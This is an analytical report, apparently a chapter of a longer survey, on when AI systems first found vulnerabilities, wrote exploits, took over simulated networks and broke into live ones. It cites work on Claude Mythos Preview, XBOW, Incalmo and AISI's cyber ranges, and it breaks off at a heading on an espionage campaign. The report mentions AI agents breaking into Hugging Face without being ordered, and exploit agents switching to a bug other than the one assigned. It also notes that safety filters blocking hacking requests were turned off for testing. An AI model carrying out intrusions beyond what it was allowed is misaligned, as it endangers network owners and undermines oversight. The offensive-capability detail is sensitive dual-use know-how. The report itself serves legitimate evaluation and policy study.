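Three old bugs found by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview differed greatly in their consequences. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old bug in the free operating system OpenBSD that let an outsider crash a machine over the network, but do nothing more. A 16-year-old bug in the video software FFmpeg let an attacker write a few bytes outside the proper area of memory, but the team thought it would be hard to exploit. For a 17-year-old bug in FreeBSD, another free operating system, the model wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet full control of a file server.

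These cases are hard to tell apart by reading the code. The FreeBSD bug looked unexploitable at first because a standard defense should have blocked the attack, and only an attempt to exploit it revealed that the defense didn't cover that part of the program. Calling a bug "likely exploitable" is therefore a prediction that only a working exploit can confirm.

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, caused about 250 crashes on the lowest two steps and only one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the lowest two steps and took full control of ten programs.

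### Bugs found where people pointed

In May 2025, Heelan was looking for flaws in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He had found one by hand and wanted to know whether OpenAI's model o3 could find it too. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* describes giving the model code and instructions, but no tools and no way to run anything. He selected about 3,300 lines of code around his bug, explained what ksmbd does, and told the model to look only for flaws in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. In 100 runs, o3 found the bug eight times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it three times, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

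He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines and ran it another 100 times. It found the known bug only once, but among the other reports Heelan noticed a similar bug he hadn't known about. Two connections could share a login session, and if one logged off at the wrong moment, the other would keep using memory that the kernel had freed. Linux's developers fixed the bug, and its entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, links to their patches.

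Heelan estimated about fifty false reports for every real one. He knew ksmbd well enough to direct the model and recognize the real report, so this was far from autonomous discovery. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a vulnerability "of that nature", meaning one that depends on how simultaneous connections share data. The model found this kernel bug just by reading code, and maintainers confirmed it. Ortega's 2024 claim about OpenBSD lacked such confirmation.

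That July, Google said that only attackers had known about CVE-2025-6965, another flaw in SQLite, and that Big Sleep had found it before they could use it. The Record quoted Google as saying it believed this was the first time an AI agent had been used "to directly foil efforts to exploit a vulnerability in the wild".

The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), describes a smaller role for the agent. It credits the find to Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". Google issued the CVE number, so it probably wrote the wording too. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that Google refused to give any details of how it had stopped the attackers.

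The flaw was real, and SQLite's developers fixed it, but outsiders can't check whether an attack was about to happen. A US government note added to the entry in April 2026 records that a proof of concept existed and lists no active attacks. One would expect the same note whether Google stopped an attack or no attack was close. Either way, a person led the work, and it found one bug.

### Bugs found with nobody at the controls

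In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, seven systems ran for about 143 hours with no human help allowed. Each had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to Zhang and colleagues, who studied the competition, most of the planted flaws were handmade and based on past ones, so that models couldn't have memorized them.

The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Many accounts, and the original slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, give the total number of planted flaws as 70. DARPA later corrected this to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. In the 2024 semifinal, the share was 37%.

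The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. Maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six. These 18 are better evidence of zero-day discovery, but they are the combined total for seven systems, so no single system found dozens. As in the semifinal, a crash was enough to prove a flaw.

The language models' contribution to this is hard to determine. Five teams used models both to look for flaws directly and to help fuzzers, while the other two relied on fuzzing and used models for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. The organizers again supplied the harnesses.

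DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. The slides define this as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, including a patch or a correct verdict on someone else's bug report, so it is not the average cost of finding a bug. Total spending was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, although the money also paid for the patches and for several teams finding the same flaws.

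### Bugs in quantity, checked afterward

XBOW tested its system on live websites through HackerOne, where outsiders report flaws to companies, often for a reward. HackerOne ranks participants, and on June 24, 2025, XBOW announced that its system had reached the top of the US ranking. It announced $75 million in new investment the same day.

XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the system as fully autonomous, but people helped work out which websites the programs' rules allowed it to test. They also reviewed every finding before submitting it, because of HackerOne's policy on automated tools.

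Separate software had already screened the findings. For example, to check whether an attacker could insert a script into a page, it opened the page in a browser and looked for signs that the script had run. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's work, recommended checks that don't rely on AI and gave an audience what he hoped were good reasons "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

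XBOW submitted nearly 1,060 reports. By the time of the announcement, the programs had resolved 130 and accepted another 303, mostly without fixing the problem. They had marked 208 as duplicates and 209 as "informative", a label for reports that usually don't require a fix. In total, the programs had accepted about 41% of the reports. XBOW also claimed in its announcement that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

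The severity ratings are also hard to interpret. XBOW reported that in the previous 90 days, program owners had rated 54 of its reports critical and 242 high. But they had rated 885 reports in all, and only about 600 of XBOW's reports had been accepted or were still open, so many of the rated reports must have been closed as duplicates or for other reasons. Still, it is very unlikely that these included nearly all of the 296 reports rated critical or high.

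In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported a larger number of bugs in software that people install on their own machines. Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The researchers gave the model a simulated computer with ordinary programming tools, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions for using them.

The model removed duplicates from the crashes it found and ranked the rest. Anthropic's security staff then checked each bug by hand and wrote patches, and later brought in outside researchers to help. People chose the projects, but they did most of their work after the model had found something.

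AI Skeptic's blog post *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* treated the news as familiar because its author had discussed the same ability in October 2025. This is a fair point about whether models could find vulnerabilities, but it doesn't address how many they found. A more serious weakness was that the figure of 500 came from Anthropic itself, and most of the bugs were not yet public.

A project with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provided a better test because Mozilla judged the results. Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks and found its first vulnerability after twenty minutes. At first, Anthropic's researchers checked each bug themselves, but Mozilla asked them to send everything in bulk. The researchers sent 112 reports, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). These included 22 vulnerabilities,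 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

Anthropic later wrote that all 112 reports were true positives. The lower count includes only security vulnerabilities, and most of the reports described other real bugs. Counting every confirmed bug would have made the total five times as large.

### How much outsiders had confirmed by November 2026

Anthropic's vulnerability count rose from hundreds to thousands with Mythos Preview. When the company announced the model on April 7, 2026, outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of them. By then, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

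Anthropic (2026) now publishes running totals for all its models. These were the figures on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But Anthropic hired the firms, and their total includes duplicates of bugs that maintainers already knew about and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without this review. Anthropic defines "acknowledged" to mean only that the maintainer responded.

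Patches are the best evidence in the table, as Anthropic points out, and maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported bugs. Some of the rest may not deserve a fix, but maintainers also have far more reports to handle than before. The 629 patches are therefore a safe minimum for the number of useful findings, which is probably several times higher.

Anthropic also publishes cryptographic fingerprints of findings it can't yet describe. The date beside each fingerprint comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the posting date, which is the only date that would count in a dispute over who was first.

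Some evidence comes from outside the company. Epoch AI found that the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs in June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly number before the Mythos Preview announcement. This doesn't show which flaws AI found, and OpenAI had also started a large effort to find and fix bugs, but AI probably had a lot to do with the increase.

### Who first found serious bugs in quantity

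The main candidates differ in how much people did and in what outsiders confirmed:

| Result | Published | What people did | Outside confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heelan, with o3 | May 2025 | Chose the code and type of flaw; sorted the reports | Linux's developers fixed one bug |
| XBOW | June 2025 | Helped select targets; reviewed every report | Program owners accepted 433 reports |
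| Big Sleep, CVE-2025-6965 | July 2025 | A Google analyst led the discovery | SQLite's developers fixed one bug |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | August 2025 | Nothing during the run; supplied harnesses beforehand | Organizers scored 54 planted flaws and counted 18 real ones |
| Anthropic, with Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Chose projects; checked bugs before reporting them | Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity |

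Google came close in 2024 with its harness-writing system, but a fuzzer did the searching, and the best-known flaw it found was of low severity. XBOW's system investigated websites as an agent, and the companies that ran them accepted hundreds of its reports. XBOW's system therefore gets credit for the milestone, with a priority date of June 2025.

But the reports were mostly about companies' websites, and fixing a bug in one protects only that company and its users. For bugs in software that many organizations install, the milestone should be dated to February 2026, when Anthropic published its figure of 500. Anthropic counted these bugs itself, but Mozilla's ratings and the later reviews make the figure believable.

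### From an unknown bug to a working exploit

With a website, finding a flaw can be nearly the same as exploiting it. When XBOW's browser check showed that an inserted script had run, the attack had already worked. XBOW also found flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server or query its database. It had therefore probably turned many unknown flaws into working exploits by June 2025. The date could be earlier. In December 2024 the company wrote about a flaw in the program Zoo-Project that let an outsider download any file, which would count if XBOW's system had actually downloaded one.

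A memory-safety bug usually takes much more work to exploit, because the attacker has to turn a small error into control of the program despite its defenses. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* tested whether AI agents could do this with QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. An agent he built on Claude Opus 4.5 found a previously unknown vulnerability in it. He then built other agents on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and asked them to write exploits under six combinations of defenses and goals. The goals included opening a command prompt and writing a file.

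The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios, and Opus 4.5 succeeded in four. Most scenarios took less than an hour, and a full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The hardest scenario took GPT-5.2 just over three hours and cost about $50, or $150 including the other agents Heelan was running at the same time.

Heelan chose the goals and gave the agents the bug, but he didn't help them write the exploits. Software checked each exploit by testing whether QuickJS could do something it normally can't. He published the code and raw data, so anyone can rerun the experiment, which makes this one of the easiest results in the record to confirm.

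He cautioned that QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox. He also noted that the agents got past its defenses through gaps human experts already knew about, so they hadn't broken any defense in a fundamentally new way.

Three months later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which extended the result to much harder targets. The clearest example is the FreeBSD exploit. Staff asked the model to find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, and several hours later it had finished an attack without further help. An independent company had recently got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same bug, but a person had to guide it.

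Carlini and colleagues also reported nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two to four Linux vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user full control of the machine. It found and exploited flaws in every major web browser, although staff worked with it to make some of those attacks more severe.

After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the model hadn't managed to exploit any of the flaws that an attacker could reach over a network. It also couldn't write a working exploit for a bug in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

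In the announcement's most quoted result, Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit 181 times for bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. The 181 figure counts successful attempts rather than separate bugs. Mozilla had already patched the bugs, and the exploits attacked Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own, without the sandbox that protects users of the full browser.

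Anthropic acknowledged that readers couldn't verify many of its claims about unknown bugs, because publishing the exploits would have endangered people who didn't yet have a fix. By November, its public list included the FreeBSD flaw and two Linux flaws that let ordinary users gain extra privileges. The list helps confirm that the bugs were real, but it is weaker evidence that the model wrote the exploits alone.

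### What the exploit benchmarks add

Two benchmarks from May 2026 come closer to an independent test. Both use known bugs, so they measure only the ability to turn a bug into an exploit.

The larger one, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that triggers the bug and has to turn it into an exploit that retrieves a hidden string. It had one attempt of up to two hours, with the software's standard defenses turned off. The AI developers had also turned off the filters that block hacking requests. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit.

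Under these conditions, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15. Some of the bugs may be impossible to exploit, so a perfect score probably isn't achievable.

When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with standard defenses on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. These counts better reflect the risk to a well-maintained system, although a determined attacker wouldn't stop after one two-hour attempt.

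Agents often retrieved the hidden string using a different bug from the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 90 times, and the researchers left these successes out of the main scores. In some cases the agent had decided the assigned bug was useless and searched for another. The software was often old, so many of these other bugs may already have been public.

University researchers designed the benchmark, but Anthropic itself ran the trials of Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues report that the model received an extra file of instructions, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that every model had identical prompts.

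The scoring also differed slightly. For most models, two AI judges decided whether the agent had used the right bug, but only a Claude judge scored Mythos Preview. In a check against human experts, Claude wrongly accepted two of 58 exploits, while the OpenAI judge made no mistakes. These differences could have added a few successes, but they can't explain the gap between 157 for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6, because Anthropic tested both models and Claude judged both in the same way.

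The other benchmark, ExploitBench, comes from Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, the co-founder of the company behind Mayhem. It covers 41 bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, with the engine's own sandbox turned on. Mythos Preview gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 21 cases. The next best result was two cases, from a model with specialized private software around it. Anthropic again ran its own models, but a program scored the exploits, and Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts.

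### Credit for a plain model

Heelan gets credit for the first working zero-day exploits for memory-safety bugs, in January 2026. Anthropic confirmed and extended the result in April, and OpenAI confirmed it again less than five months later, in its September report on Astra's exploits.

Heelan used one of Anthropic's models, so the three months between his demonstration and Anthropic's don't mean that its models were behind. His experiment also showed that models from two rival developers could do the task at the same time.

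Credit is harder to assign when the tester adds very little, but XBOW and Heelan both added enough that it makes sense to credit them rather than the model's supplier. XBOW built a large system for choosing targets and checking results. Anybody with access to o3 could have sent it the code containing Heelan's Linux bug, but few people would have known which code to send or recognized the one good report among dozens of bad ones.

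The case for crediting the tester is weaker with Mythos Preview. Its instructions for finding bugs were little more than a request for a vulnerability, and Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for exploits in the evening and had one by morning. An outside customer who did the same would have chosen the target and paid for the model's use, but nearly all the skill would have come from the model.

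The customer should still get the priority date, because the date records who first showed publicly that something could be done. But the record should also show that the model had almost no added software, so that readers don't mistake early access for expertise. Anthropic both developed and tested Mythos Preview and at first gave access only to selected partners, so few other groups had a chance to publish first.

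## Taking over a simulated network

A working exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine, but the data they want is often on another, as it was at Equifax. In an autonomous network intrusion, an AI system attacks several machines, using what it gains on one to reach the next, without a person choosing the steps. People may still set the goal and the starting point.

Incalmo, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, has the best claim to have been the first to take over a simulated network, in January 2025. A language model chose the steps, but purpose-built software carried them out. The first model known to have taken over a simulated network without such software was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in a test that AISI reported in April 2026.

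### Why one machine is not enough

The MIT agent of 2023 broke into a single machine but couldn't get the stolen files out. Small failures like this add up in an attack on a network, which takes many steps. If an attack takes 32 steps in a row and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete about 19% of its attempts. At 90% per step, it will complete about 3%. Real agents do better than this because they can often retry a failed step, but a weakness that is barely noticeable in a short exercise can still make a long attack fail.

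The agent also has to remember which machines it controls, which passwords it has found and what it can reach from each machine. A password that looks useless on one machine may, ten steps later, give access to another.

In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, the first version of the Incalmo paper, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) built ten networks of 25 to 50 machines and told three language models to steal data or reach certain machines. Ordinary software ran the models' commands on an attack machine that already had all the necessary tools. In one of 150 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stole one of 25 files, and the other 149 achieved none of their goals. PentestGPT, with a person typing in its commands, achieved nothing in 30 attempts.

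The models could scan a network, but they often tried to exploit flaws that weren't there, or had the right idea and got the command wrong. In a later test of a similar system, the group classed 47% to 90% of that system's commands as irrelevant, depending on the model and the network. A wrong command also sets an agent back further on a network than on a single machine, because an agent that bungles the exploit for a web server never reaches the databases behind it.

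The group couldn't test OpenAI's o1, probably one of the strongest models available at the time, because its safeguards blocked it from carrying out attacks. The best models of early 2025 may therefore have been somewhat better at such attacks than the results suggest.

### Early attempts, 2024 and 2025

The first tests on networks, in early 2024, left out much of what makes a network hard to attack. In March 2024, researchers at the University of California, Irvine and Microsoft described AutoAttacker, a system for carrying out the steps an attacker takes after getting into a network. They gave it 14 separate tasks, such as gaining extra privileges on a machine, on a test network of Windows and Linux machines. The model planned each task and wrote the commands, with help from Metasploit and a store of its own earlier successes. GPT-4 did well, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 mostly failed. Because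 the researchers had already divided the work into tasks, AutoAttacker didn't have to plan a whole attack.

Meta's CyberSecEval 3, from the summer of 2024, tested models on a whole attack, but on a single target. Llama 3 models ran an attack machine without human help and tried to complete the stages of a ransomware attack on a vulnerable Windows machine. They found the services it was running but didn't break in. Singer and colleagues quote Meta's conclusion that its largest model "showed limited progress" and had no substantial advantage over scripted tools in planning.

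MITRE, the nonprofit that runs the CVE list, published a set of tests called OCCULT in February 2025. One part consisted of multiple-choice questions about attack techniques, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got more than 90% of them right. In another, models chose their own moves as the attacker in CyberLayer, MITRE's network simulation. Newer Llama and Mixtral models did better there than older ones. Neither part is good evidence that a model could take over a network, since a model can choose a sensible action in a simulation and still write a command that fails on a real computer.

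Also in February 2025, Happe and Cito, who had tested GPT-3.5 on a Linux machine in 2023, published a study of a more realistic target, a free practice network of Windows servers called Game of Active Directory. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and permissions, so whoever controls it can usually control every Windows machine in the company. They gave their agent a machine inside the network and let it plan and carry out its own attack. The agent attacked several machines and took over some user accounts, but not the whole network.

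Later that year, the security company Horizon3.ai announced that its product NodeZero was the first AI to take over all of Game of Active Directory, and had done so in 14 minutes. The evidence came from the company itself. More importantly, NodeZero was on sale before ChatGPT existed and used conventional planning software to move through networks. Unless Horizon3.ai can show that a language model chose the steps, the result should be classed with Mayhem's 2016 win as automatic hacking rather than hacking by a language model.

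*AEGIS* (January 2026), a paper about planning attacks for cyber defense exercises, described tests of language-model tools on several machines as still limited to narrow areas, such as Active Directory, or to a restricted set of actions.

### How Incalmo works

Singer's group had five researchers at Carnegie Mellon and one at Anthropic. The models kept writing bad commands, so the group stopped asking them to write any.

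With Incalmo, the model chooses from five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining extra privileges, looking for useful information and copying data out. Ordinary software carries out the chosen task. If the model decides to move to a server with a known flaw, for example, the software finds a matching exploit and runs it. Incalmo also records the machines and passwords found so far and suggests routes that may be open. A person supplies the goal and the network's outside addresses, and the model then works without human help.

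In the January 2025 version of the paper, models using Incalmo achieved at least part of their goal on nine of the ten networks and all of it on five. The abstract counts all nine as successes, but some of those attacks may have stolen only one file, so the five complete successes are better evidence of a takeover.

The figure people are most likely to see comes from a much larger test in the current version of the paper. The researchers expanded the set to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines and allowed five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each. They compared Incalmo with ExpertPromptShell, the best existing system they had tried, in which the model writes its own commands. Both used Claude Sonnet 4, which is newer than the January 2025 date in the paper's number. The text also mentions GPT-5, so this version appeared in August 2025 or later.

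| Result over five attempts | Incalmo, out of 40 networks | ExpertPromptShell, out of 40 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reached at least one target in at least one attempt | 37 | 3 |
| Reached at least one target in every attempt | 28 | 0 |
| Reached at least half of the targets, counting all attempts together | 21 | 0 |
| Reached every target, counting all attempts together | 9 | 0 |

The targets were important files on ten of the networks and full control of key machines on the other 30. The researchers chose the definition in the first row because companies judge human testers in a similar way, and one stolen database can be a disaster. But an attacker who reaches one target hasn't taken over the network. The number of networks taken over is closer to nine than 37, and even on those nine the system may have needed more than one attempt to reach every target.

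### An attack on a copy of Equifax

One of the networks was a replica of Equifax's, based on public reports of the 2017 breach. Sonnet 4 scanned it from outside and broke into a web server that gave it no further access. It then broke into a second server, found unencrypted passwords and used them to get into the databases. It copied the data from each database to a web server and downloaded it from there. Incalmo could extract the data from all 48 databases in 54 minutes.

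The real attackers were inside for about 76 days, but the comparison is unfair because they had to avoid being noticed, while nobody was guarding the replica. Sonnet 4's training data may also have included accounts of the breach. Still, the model recovered from a dead end and identified what the passwords were for, which earlier agents had rarely done.

The model was worse at detecting what it had missed. The three networks it failed on all required scans from both inside and outside, and it didn't seem to account for the possibility that the two could give different results. On some others, it stopped after reaching a single target, although Incalmo could have provided more routes.

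### How much of the work the model did

The researchers tested which parts of Incalmo mattered, mostly on the ten original networks. When they replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 simpler ones, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit, none of ten models reached a target on any network. In another test, on three networks, they kept the high-level tasks but had Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry them out instead of the ordinary software, and it failed on all three. When the model took over only one kind of task, such as moving to another machine, it could still succeed.

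The ordinary software was therefore essential. Planning seems to have been the easier part, because even small, cheap models reached a target on at least six of the ten networks with Incalmo's help. The models did plan, since they could often find a way through without Incalmo's records and suggested routes, although they succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

Caldera, an automatic attack tool that doesn't use a language model, did badly on these networks and often attacked its own machine. This is some evidence that the model's choices mattered, though Caldera didn't have Incalmo's other advantages.

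Incalmo used only known flaws, and its first version had just five exploits, so a real network might contain none of the flaws it could exploit. The same group built both Incalmo and the networks it attacked. At first the group kept the system private while it warned AI developers, so outsiders couldn't check the January results. It has since released the software and the test networks, and anyone can now try other models on them.

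### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI gave models much less help when it tested them on "The Last Ones", a 32-step range that Folkerts and colleagues described in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). The security company SpecterOps helped AISI with its ranges. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page advertising the company's services, includes AISI's thanks for designing and building them.

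The models had general-purpose tools and wrote their own commands. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The model learned whether it had completed the attack but got no hints about its progress. AISI kept these methods simple to find out what a model could do without a specially designed attack system.

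Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The three finished attempts raised Mythos Preview's average; the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, not much further than Opus 4.6 typically got. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

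The same model failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial site. It got stuck in the part of the range that resembles an ordinary office network, so its failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a later version of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", the industrial range, in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete "Cooling Tower". Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* dates AISI's update to May 13.

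A small improvement at each step may be enough to raise the success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. If a model had the same chance of completing each of the 32 steps and couldn't retry, its success rate per step would only have to rise from about 96% to 98%. Each version made only ten attempts, so some of the difference could also be luck.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did the same. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it had finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, a result AISI announced at the end of April. AISI's May update gives 3 of 10. By either count, the ability wasn't unique to Anthropic's model, although both counts come from the same tester and the same range.

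Besides having no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, the simulated networks were small, and their designers had built in a weak path for the models to find, so an attack was certain to be possible. The models also began with access to the networks, so they didn't have to break in from the internet. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

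### Which result marks the milestone

Both Incalmo and Mythos Preview attacked several machines in sequence without a person choosing the steps. Incalmo's models gave instructions to software already programmed to carry them out, while Mythos Preview had to write the commands itself and correct its own mistakes.

Incalmo should get credit for the milestone, with a priority date of January 2025. The definition requires that no person choose the steps, but doesn't require the model to type the commands. The MIT agent gets credit for exploiting a known flaw even though its exploit came ready-made from Metasploit, so holding Incalmo to a stricter rule would be inconsistent. Incalmo's models also started outside the network, which is more than AISI asked for.

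The argument against this is that Incalmo's software removed most of the difficulty. The same models were almost useless without it, and many people who hear that an AI took over a network will imagine it working alone. AISI gets credit for the first demonstration with a general agent, in April 2026, using a model supplied by Anthropic. The record should include both dates because the 15 months between them show how long it took for models to stop needing purpose-built help.

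Happe and Cito's agent nearly met the second definition in February 2025, because it ran real commands on a network of several machines, but it did not take over the whole network. If it had, AISI's date would be more than a year too late.

Academic researchers produced Incalmo, with a contribution from an AI developer. AISI ran its test for safety reasons, on a range that a commercial company helped to build.

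In 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on attacking what it calls a real network, from first scouting to control of the accounts system. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap piece of surrounding software closed the gap between it and the other models. As with Incalmo, good software made up for a weaker model, so an attacker without access to the strongest model might do nearly as well with an ordinary one and the right tools.

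Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also concludes that testing models by themselves understates the risk. The firm has a financial interest in the subject, since it argues that the United States needs to invest in AI for both attack and defense and could expect to be paid for that work. But its test is useful evidence from a group other than AISI that Mythos could complete a network attack.

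### Networks with defenses

Neither Incalmo nor "The Last Ones" included active defenders. In April 2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* put AI defenders on the same networks as AI attackers. The defenders reduced the attackers' success rates by 0 to 55%.

AISI responded with Zero Energy, a range that took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Active Directory systems for the office, administration and research. SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted route to the goal, and its machines ran software that automatically blocks suspicious activity. The models began with a connection to the network but no password, and had to obtain the data that would give them control of the research systems.

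GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts in November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The five hours in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) was the time of the fastest attempt, which cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

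These attacks also required more original work than the earlier ones. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, tested those theories, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI describes the result as a rapid advance since April. Its chief executive had expected the range to remain a challenge for models for much longer.

Zero Energy was still easier to take over than a well-run company network. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had no security team, human or AI, to respond to the attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations now rely on.

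A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models an advantage that AISI hadn't intended. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, and they used this to reach protected services directly, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Real networks contain mistakes like this too, but this one meant the test didn't fully measure whether the models could get past the outer defenses.

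## Breaking into live networks

An AI system reaches the live-network milestone when it gets into machines that a real organization depends on, without a person choosing the steps. Unlike a cyber range, which is built for exercises and can be reset afterward, a live network has real users, data worth stealing, and an owner who may object to the intrusion.

AI has broken into live networks in tests that the owner agreed to, in attacks by criminals or spies, and without anyone ordering it. XBOW's tests of companies' websites, announced in June 2025, are probably the earliest case, but there is little evidence that its system went beyond the websites. The first reported case of AI moving through live networks was an espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. The first unordered intrusion to become public was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform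 for sharing AI models and data.

### With permission: the university test

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten security professionals look for flaws in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines while people were using it. Each participant had a student-level account. The professionals received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours to work.

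The Stanford-led group built its own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model gives tasks to other agents, up to eight at once in these tests. A separate module checks each finding before submitting it. One version used GPT-5 throughout, while the other used a mixture of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the agents below it. Findings scored higher for severity and technical difficulty, and exploiting a flaw earned more points than just confirming it.

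| Participant | Reports | Share valid | Score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |

ARTEMIS came second partly because of how the results were scored. By number of valid findings, it would have come third. The $18 an hour cited in the abstract, compared with $60 for a professional, is the cost of the version that came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

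ARTEMIS made more false reports than most of the ten professionals, eight of whom made none. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten found, because exploiting it required using a graphical interface. But it exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its page.

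The test was more realistic than a cyber range, but it didn't show whether ARTEMIS could avoid detection. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them.

ARTEMIS reached the milestone by getting into a machine that the university used. But it tended to report a flaw and move on, whereas the best professionals were more likely to exploit a flaw to get further into the network. The result confirms XBOW's and extends it from websites to an internal network. It counts as academic work, and a Stanford grant and an unrestricted gift from OpenAI paid for it.

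### The espionage campaign

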